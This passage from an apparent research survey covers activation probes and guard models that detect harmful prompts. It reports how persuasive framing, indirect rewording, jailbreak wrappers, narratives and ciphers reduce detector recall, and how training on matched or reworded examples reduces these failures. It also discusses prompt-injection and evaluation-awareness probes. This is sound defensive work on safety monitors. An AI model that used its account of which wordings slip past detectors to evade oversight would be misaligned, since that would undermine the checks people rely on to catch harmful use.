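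None of these detectors came close to the best performance possible from the text alone. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that reads the prompt alongside a written definition of harm and some examples. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, and Jev is too expensive to compete with a probe. But it has no access to the 15 models' activations, so the prompts must contain much more evidence of harm than the probes detected.

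### Results by type of rewording

The overall drop combines the effects of rewording, new sources and harder harmless prompts. To isolate the effect of rewording, Mishra and colleagues tested the original and reworded versions of each harmful request against the same plain harmless prompts. Surface rewording lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by 0.02 with 2,000. Persuasive framing lowered it by between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data did not solve the problem.

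A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class performed no worse when prompts were persuasively framed, while the embedding classifiers did perform worse. On these prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than logistic regression on embeddings, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. This is the study's best evidence that activations contain useful information that sentence embeddings lack.

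The test contains no harmless requests with persuasive framing. People seldom argue at length that a harmless question is legitimate, so a probe that flagged prompts for containing such arguments would also do well. Another of the study's results makes this plausible. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms on familiar harmless prompts, the probe flagged 72% of the persuasive prompts that the models had answered, 79% of the disguised harmful prompts, and 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Some of its apparent robustness is therefore a tendency to flag any unusual prompt.

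The disguised prompts include both harmful and harmless ones, so they show whether a detector tends to flag too much or too little. At its published threshold, Latent Guard on Qwen3-32B missed 80% of the disguised harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 3% of the disguised harmless ones. On Gemma 3 12B it missed 11% and wrongly flagged 79%. In every model, its two error rates added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, compared with 1 for random flagging. For Llama Guard 3 the sum was 0.50.

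Persuasive framing caused a different kind of failure in Llama Guard 3, which flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged. The rest scored below the threshold but mostly still above harmless prompts. No type of rewording lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03.

Zhao and colleagues found that Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on persuasive jailbreaks, while Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 had the higher AUROC on persuasive prompts, by 0.119. The results differ partly because Zhao and colleagues compared verdicts at each detector's default threshold, where Llama Guard 3 is weak, while Mishra and colleagues compared how well the detectors ranked prompts.

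Probes also had an advantage on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Mishra and colleagues reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged as many of these prompts as the model refused, which was 4% for the median model. The linear probe then caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused, while the embedding MLP caught only 3 points more. Both detectors were trained on similar prompts, since most of the harmless training prompts came from benchmarks of harmless requests that sound harmful, but the embedding MLP learned much less from them.

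At the new threshold, the linear probe had fewer false alarms on prompts with alarming words but many more on harmless prompts in a jailbreak wrapper. It wrongly flagged 59% of these wrapped prompts, while the median model refused 4% of them.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two read positions

The probe results so far come from activations at the last token of the request. Reading the activations a few tokens later, just before the reply, changes the results considerably, as Zhao and colleagues' work on the two positions would suggest.

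Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, then compared the exceptions with these two averages. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful average at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless average just before the reply. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. In a Llama 2 model, they found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. *HARC* reports separate directions in five model families, although they come close together in some middle layers.

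Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by adding each one to the model's activations. After a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which suggests that it changed the model's judgment of the request. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

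The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues explained that the refusal direction mostly makes the model more likely to output such words. It could therefore produce a "No" even if the model's judgment had changed.

The method for identifying the exceptions also has a problem. For the first read position, Zhao and colleagues ran the model without the template tokens that normally follow a request, and used its replies to decide which requests counted as answered. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with 18 models, refusals became rarer mainly because the replies stopped making sense. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests that counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those with a genuine answer fell from 88% to 10%. Most of the added requests are ones the model would normally refuse, so it isn't surprising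 that their activations resemble those of refused requests.

### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues therefore tested the separation in another way. A detector's score could reflect whether the model represents the request as harmful, whether it is about to refuse, or both. Models refuse most openly harmful requests, so the two usually coincide, and a high AUROC for harm doesn't show which of them the score reflects.

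At the request's last token, Latent Guard's score had an AUROC of 0.71 for separating harmful prompts that a model refused from harmful prompts that it answered. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same 200 examples reached 0.62 from the text alone. Some requests are more likely than others to be refused, whatever the model, and a detector can learn this from the text.

The better test uses only prompts on which two models disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's detector separates the prompts that A refused from those that it answered, among prompts that B treated the opposite way. The disagreement statistic is

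$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose model A refused prompts 1 and 2 and answered prompts 3 and 4, while model B did the reverse. A detector without access to either model scores prompts 1 to 4 as 5, 3, 4 and 1. For A, the refused prompt scores higher than the answered one in three of the four pairs, so $\pi_{AB} = 3/4$. For B, it scores higher in one of the four, so $\pi_{BA} = 1/4$. The two values add to 1, and $\Pi_{AB}$ is zero.

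The same happens with any score that doesn't depend on the model. If each model's detector followed that model's own refusals perfectly, both values and $\Pi_{AB}$ would be 1. In practice the refusal labels contain errors, and even the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gives only 0.45 to 0.49. That range is a more realistic reference for a pure plan than 1.

The table shows the median results for Latent Guard in its original form. The first three rows come from 1,048 separate prompts on which the models' refusals varied, and the last two from the reworded prompts.

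| Latent Guard, original training | Last token of the request | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, refused against answered harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, among prompts that equally many other models refused | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement statistic | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Disagreement statistic, reworded prompts | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Recall, reworded prompts | 22.5% | 43.9% |

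The scores at the request's last token are almost independent of what the particular model will do, which is consistent with their reflecting a judgment of the request. On the reworded prompts, the statistic was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 detectors at this position, including four that Mishra and colleagues built specifically to detect refusal. Just before the reply, Latent Guard's score mostly follows the model's decision. This link first appears about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers and is strongest in the late layers.

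So the results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues described, but the test can't rule out a component shared by all 15 models' plans to refuse, because that would also give a statistic of zero. The plans were far from identical, though, since every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts.

### Why the later position catches more

With the same 200 training examples, moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply nearly doubled its recall on the reworded prompts, from 22.5% to 43.9%. The models' own refusals caught 32.1% at the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard clearly beat the refusals in 12 models and clearly lost to them in none. (The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the gap between the two medians.)

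A detector of the model's plan can catch more than the model's refusals because a refusal is all or nothing, while the score also records how close the model came to refusing. In the typical model, 32 of every 100 harmful prompts led to a refusal and 68 to an answer. Latent Guard caught 94% of the refused prompts and 18% of the answered ones:

$$0.94 \times 32 + 0.18 \times 68 \approx 30 + 12 = 42.$$

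It gave up about two of the prompts that the model had refused and gained about twelve that it had answered.

Many of those "answers" did not comply with the prompt. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When they had a language model grade 135 replies that this rule counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much of Latent Guard's gain therefore comes from comparing it with a crude way of counting refusals. Some of the gain is probably real, since three or four of 12 replies to prompts that Latent Guard had flagged complied outright, judging by their openings.

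Training on more harmful and harmless examples made the probe at the later position worse, though it should have improved the probe if that position provided a judgment of harm. With 100 examples per class, the linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra examples seem to have made the probe rely less on the model's decision, which was the most useful signal at that position.

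The same pattern held across all 38 detectors. Those with a disagreement statistic of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 percentage points more than the refusals did, while those with a statistic of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 points more. No detector had a statistic between 0.18 and 0.25. The relationship was weaker among detectors that shared a read position.

A detector that depends on how the model is going to respond is least likely to flag the requests that the model readily answers. Of the 750 persuasive prompts, Llama 3 8B answered 366 that neither Latent Guard, at either position, nor Llama Guard 3 flagged. The number was 411 for Gemma 3 12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B.

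These conclusions may not apply to attention probes or other detectors that combine information from many tokens. Mishra and colleagues did not test any of these, and a judgment of harm could be spread over the whole request.

### Studies in which probes did well

Activation-based detectors look much better in other researchers' results, mostly because those researchers tested different prompts and compared the detectors with different baselines.

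Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained an MLP probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and report an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak. They used only the dataset's plain prompts because they wanted to classify the intent of a request rather than detect jailbreaks. They split about 100,000 of these prompts at random, using 80% for training and 10% for testing, so the test prompts had the same source and style as the training prompts.

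This result is on familiar data, where Mishra and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier also had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Khatri and colleagues compared their probe with the published scores of guard models, but not with a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts. On two other datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, the same method had F1 scores of 83% and 84%. High accuracy on WildJailbreak's plain prompts may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the probe.

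Mohammad and Bayazıt tested disguised prompts with HERALD, their layer-by-layer detector. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on a different dataset, WildJailbreak. With OLMo 2 7B, it had an F1 score of 98.4%, against 96.9% for the best of four guard models. This result is hard to reconcile with Latent Guard's near-random verdicts on disguised prompts. HERALD learns a harm direction for each layer and a small classifier from a large training set, so it should do better than a method that only compares averages. The training and test data may also be similar, because several of the same researchers built both datasets.

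HERALD's results varied a lot between datasets. With the same OLMo model, its F1 score was 75% on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and 73% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The best guard model scored 79% on ToxicChat and 82% on the OpenAI dataset.

The study compared HERALD with the guard models and two other methods that use the host model. One is a linear classifier on the model's embedding layer. If its input is the token vectors from before the first layer, it has access to which words occur but to almost nothing about their context, which would make it similar to a word-count classifier. On WildJailbreak, it scored 94% with OLMo 2 and between 79% and 85% with the other three models. HERALD scored 4 to 16 points higher. A TF-IDF or sentence-embedding classifier trained on WildGuardMix would show how much of HERALD's score depends on access to activations.

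The third study changed the model instead of the prompts. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight chat models. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of those models that had been further trained on harmless data, such as ordinary instructions or maths problems. This training made many of the models refuse less, and one complied with 92% of harmful requests.

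The probes' AUROC never fell below 0.9987 at the last token of the request. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the last token before the reply. Cao and colleagues also tracked the requests that these models had begun to answer, on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. These requests were still at 0.95 at their last token, but at 0.39 just before the reply. This strongly supports the distinction between a judgment and a plan, because the behaviour changed while the prompts stayed the same.

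This test doesn't show that probes are robust to rewording or better than text-only classifiers. A TF-IDF classifier would pass it perfectly, because its only input is the prompt, which further training of the chat model can't change.

The near-perfect AUROC also depended on where the prompts came from. In both the probes' training data and the main test, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. On requests from new sources, the AUROC at the end of the request was 0.83 to 0.96, even in the original chat models. When the harmless prompts were written to look harmful, it was 0.67 to 0.93. Cao and colleagues conclude that the difference in sources explains part of the near-perfect result.

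They also report how the probes performed on the new requests at their original thresholds, which had worked on familiar prompts. Probes applied at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the harmless ones that looked harmful. Probes applied just before the reply flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of those harmless ones. Neither position gave a usable filter at these thresholds.

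## Training detectors on reworded prompts

One remedy for a detector that treats wording as evidence of harm is to train it on data in which wording doesn't predict the label. According to Karne, a style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a cue for that label. That would explain why Wang and colleagues' probes relied on the phrasing of their harmful training prompts.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) measures the strength of such a cue by a number $p$. The cue accompanies a share $p$ of the examples with one label and $1-p$ of those with the other. In a naive Bayes classifier, the cue would then change the score by

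$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.95$ this is 2.9, more than the weight of "cheat" in the made-up exam classifier. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, so the style can stay in the training data.

The idea comes from work on counterfactually augmented data, in which people edit an example just enough to change its label and add the result to the training set. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied this method to deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right 69% of the time, which should have been impossible without accidental cues. Retraining it on a mixture of original and edited examples lowered its accuracy to 44%, so most of the cues had stopped working.

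Training on edited examples also helped a classifier that received both sentences. When it was trained on 8,300 original examples, its accuracy was 78% on original examples and 45% on examples with edited premises. When it was trained on a mixture of original and edited examples of the same total size, its accuracy was 74% and 65%, respectively. Training on 500,000 original examples raised accuracy on edited premises to only 54%, so adding more original examples helped less than including edited ones.

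Edits can also make useful cues less predictive of the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when several features determine the label but the edits change only some of them. Suppose every harmful request about a neighbour's bicycle lock gets a harmless partner about the asker's own lock, with the rest of the sentence unchanged. The phrase "without anyone noticing" then appears equally often under both labels, and a classifier may learn to ignore it, although it is evidence of harm in other requests.

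### Fine-tuning a guard model on several wordings

Karne applied the principle to Qwen3Guard, a guard model that had missed most of the indirect requests. The training set used 450 of the 647 harmful requests and the test set used the other 197, so no version of a test request appeared in training. Karne fine-tuned the guard three times on each mixture of data and reset its threshold each time to give a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat prompts.

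In the table, "three levels" means indirect, direct and blunt versions of each request. The first results column shows recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered. The last two columns show average recall on 24 unseen benchmarks and on the five of those that use persuasive framing.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless | False alarms, XSTest | Unseen benchmarks | Persuasive framing |
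|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful prompts in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
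| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Both at three levels, plus harmless prompts with harm words and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on harmful prompts in their original wording helped somewhat, but it also made the guard flag many of XSTest's safe prompts. The harmless training prompts were ordinary chats, so words like "kill" appeared almost only in prompts labeled harmful.

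Adding the harmful rewrites to the training data raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Karne concludes that the guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. It may also have learned the style of the model that wrote the rewrites, because all the rewritten training prompts were harmful. Rewriting harmless training prompts in the same way addresses both possibilities, and doing so cut these false alarms to 1.1%.

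The usual way to reduce false alarms on harm words is to add harmless prompts that sound harmful. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, with poor results. Without the rewrites, recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. Karne argues that because OR-Bench prompts raise harm-related topics indirectly and are all labelled safe, the guard learned to discount that style, which persuasive requests and jailbreaks share.

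When the training data included rewrites of both harmful and harmless prompts, the damage was harder to notice. Recall on Karne's own indirect requests stayed at 91%, but recall on persuasive framing fell from 36% to 4%, lower than before any fine-tuning. A test built only from the kind of rewrites used in training would not have shown this drop.

Longer training doesn't explain the loss. Another version of the guard was trained for the same number of steps, with 450 harmless requests containing harm words in place of OR-Bench. Each request was written at three levels of explicitness. This version's recall on the unseen benchmarks was 53%, compared with 44% for the version trained with OR-Bench.

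The guard still needed ordinary prompts in its training data. When Karne used those harm-word prompts as the only harmless data, the guard flagged 0.3% of XSTest's safe prompts but gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chats a score near the maximum. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall on the unseen benchmarks fell to 18%.

The last row of the table combines both sets of harmless rewrites with distillation, which keeps the guard's scores for harmless prompts close to their original values. For a training prompt with the correct verdict $y$, the loss is

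$$-\log s_y + w\,h\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}.$$

Here $s_k$ and $t_k$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned guard and the original guard, respectively, assign to verdict $k$. The factor $h$ is 1 for harmless prompts and 0 for harmful ones, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two guards assign the same probabilities. The harm-word prompts lowered false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and distillation lowered them further to 4.8%. However, recall on persuasive framing was 13 points lower than without these additions.

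On unseen benchmarks, fine-tuning the guard improved detection about as much as doubling the permitted false-alarm rate would have. At a 2% false-alarm rate on ordinary chats, the original guard catches 53% of the harmful prompts in these benchmarks and flags 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. The final fine-tuned guard, at a 1% rate, catches 52% and flags 4.8%. Fine-tuning helped far more on Karne's indirect requests, of which the original guard catches only 68% even at a 10% rate. Part of what the guard learned probably applies only to rewrites like those it trained on.

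The results for Llama Guard 3 were much the same. Training it on harmful rewrites alone raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but also raised its false alarm rate on indirect harmless prompts from 0.5% to 38%. Training it on harmless rewrites as well gave 91% recall and a 1.3% false alarm rate.

### Consistency without labels

Pinneri and Louizos retrained guard models without telling them which replies were safe. Their method starts with several paraphrases of a reply and the guard's safety scores for them, $p_1, \dots, p_n$. It calculates one target $\hat p$ for the whole set and trains the guard to reduce

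$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat p\rvert,$$

the average distance of the scores from the target.

Training a guard to give every paraphrase of a reply the mean of their scores can turn correct labels into mistakes. Suppose a guard gives five versions of an unsafe reply scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where anything above 0.5 counts as safe. It labels the first three correctly. The mean is 0.52, so if the guard learned to give every version that score, it would label all five safe.

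Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target according to the skew of the scores. They convert each score to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and calculate

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1},$$

where $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. A positive $B$ means that the scores stretch further upwards from the median than downwards. The target is then the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 in the example, so training pulls the two high scores down. If the scores stretch downwards, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores it is the 40th, a little below the middle for the sake of caution.

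This procedure lowered the six guard models' average flip rates from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in five models and barely changed in the sixth. Using the mean often made verdicts even steadier, but accuracy fell because scores drifted towards "safe".

The method still treats the guard's majority judgement as correct. If a guard recognises only two of five versions of an unsafe reply, the target safety score is likely to be high, and training will teach the guard to miss those two as well. Consistent scores can also be wrong. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% in both sizes after training.

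Results on unusual styles such as legal prose were also mixed. After training, the larger Llama Guard changed its verdict on 37% of the replies it had first rated confidently unsafe, down from 58%. But it changed its verdict more often on replies it had first rated confidently safe (10%, up from 6.5%), as did the larger Granite Guardian (27%, up from 19%).

### What retraining can change in a probe

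Karne fine-tuned guard models but did not retrain any probes. The results may not carry over to probes, because fine-tuning changes a guard's own activations, while training a probe leaves the protected model's activations unchanged. In Qwen3Guard, for example, the gap in harm reading between indirect requests that Gemma refused and those it answered fell from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations after fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless rewrites. Most of these requests were in the training set, so the effect on new ones may be smaller.

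How well a probe detects harmful intent in encoded text can depend on whether the model can read the encoding. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that probes had an AUROC of about 0.60 on prompts in ciphers that a Llama model couldn't read. The model's activations contained little information about harmful intent for the probes to detect. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 0.99 without being retrained.

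Indirect requests are more promising than ciphers because Gemma could answer them. Its activations must therefore contain the information needed for the answer, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can use.

### Evidence from more than one place

The same April 2026 study proposes a different way to make probes less dependent on alarming words, by changing how they combine the scores of individual tokens. It deals with streaming probes, which update their verdict as each token arrives. The probe first averages the token scores $z_t$ over the last 16 tokens,

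$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

During training, an earlier design gave most weight to the highest of these window averages. The new design uses the mean of the eight highest, so several windows have to score high for the detector to classify text as harmful.

The windows overlap, so the top eight can all come from the same part of the text. Suppose one token scores 32 and all the others score zero. Each of the 16 windows containing that token averages 2, so the mean of the top eight is also 2. Taking eight windows therefore does not by itself limit the effect of a single word, unless the word is close to the end of the text.

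A second change targets isolated peaks more directly by adding a penalty to the loss for variance in the window scores, with more weight on high scores. The penalty applies only to harmless training texts, so a harmless conversation in which one technical term stands out gets a larger penalty than one with even scores. Applying it to harmful texts usually made the probe worse, probably because the evidence of harm can legitimately be concentrated in a few places.

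At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe's recall was 35.6% higher than strong earlier streaming probes achieved, in a comparison where AUROC was already 0.974. The gains were smaller on general high-stakes conversations. On chemistry prompts, most of the benefit came from the eight windows, and the variance penalty added less than one point on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. For the Llama model, the whole improvement was about as large as the variation between training runs.

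Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms. The chemistry training data also partly followed the one-label principle. A language model wrote a harmful and a harmless question for each combination of rule, speaker and circumstances, and the circumstances included appeals to authority and role-play. The researchers didn't train a probe without the harmless counterparts, so the effect of the pairing is unknown.

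### Gemini probes on stories and long texts

Kramár and colleagues changed how a probe pools its scores for a different purpose, to detect requests for cybersecurity misuse inside very long prompts. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from such a request, so the design they selected calculates an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

They also tested the probes on plain harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded as narratives. An automatic rater checked that the response to each narrative was harmful. The probes' training data contained no such narratives. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

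| Detector | Missed, plain requests | Missed, narratives | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 14% | 48% | 99% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 43% | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 36% | 1% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 9% | 42% | 3% | 7% | 1.2% |
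| Attention-trained probe, maximum score at test time | 8% | 4% | 0% | 17% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 21% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The selected design almost solved the problem of long prompts without being trained on any. Training on them would have taken 22 times the resources. The design barely helped with narratives. Another probe missed only 4% of narratives, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, so it doesn't solve the problem.

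Another reason narratives are a severe test is that the check for harmful responses selects prompts that a model is willing to answer, and Karne found that probes were weakest on those. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more than twice as many narratives as plain requests. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. In this case, what was missing may well have been training on both harmful and harmless narratives.

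### Probes trained on matched examples

The clearest test of such training in probes concerns prompt injections in the material that AI agents read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts nearly matched the standard probes, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

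They then added harmless examples that shared these features with the attacks. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. The table shows the share of harmless cases that a probe flagged, as a median over six models. All of these cases come from applications that had appeared in training. No probe's training data included the harmless instructions in the last column, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

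| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With attacks in plain text | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of example mainly removed the cue it balanced, as the one-label principle predicts. Clean twins only slightly reduced false alarms caused by formatting, and look-alikes reduced those caused by position less than clean twins did. The effect on harmless instructions is encouraging because these were not in the probe's training data.

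With all the additions, the probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications. In new applications, its false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks in plain text, while the standard probe flagged 95%. The same training data also improved a text-only filter, so the benefit isn't limited to detectors that use activations.

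Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, obtained an even larger improvement on another task, telling test questions from ordinary user requests. A probe trained on formatted test questions and casual requests classified 94.5% of user requests as tests after a model rewrote them in a test format. When the training set included test questions and user requests in both formats, the figure fell to 7.2%.

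However, this second figure comes from held-out prompts in the same collections, and every ordinary request came from one dataset, ShareGPT. Devbunova balanced the format but not the source, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content, much as Fomin's probes could gain from recognising a dataset.

The closest evidence for harmfulness probes comes from the same-topic pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. Probes trained on the main set of 70 pairs had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. Those sets followed similar rules, so the result is weak evidence of how the probes would perform on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The pairs also contrast two different requests, whereas Karne's training data has each request in several wordings.

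Training on pairs may not be necessary. Schwarz also built detectors from about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, using a method that accounts for how activation coordinates vary together. Without training on the pairs, these detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on the main set. At thresholds fixed in advance, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests.

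Balancing only the alarming words has had less lasting success in harmfulness probes. Tsatsos still found false alarms on OR-Bench, and Mishra and colleagues still found them on harmless prompts in a jailbreak wrapper, a style their training sets had not balanced.
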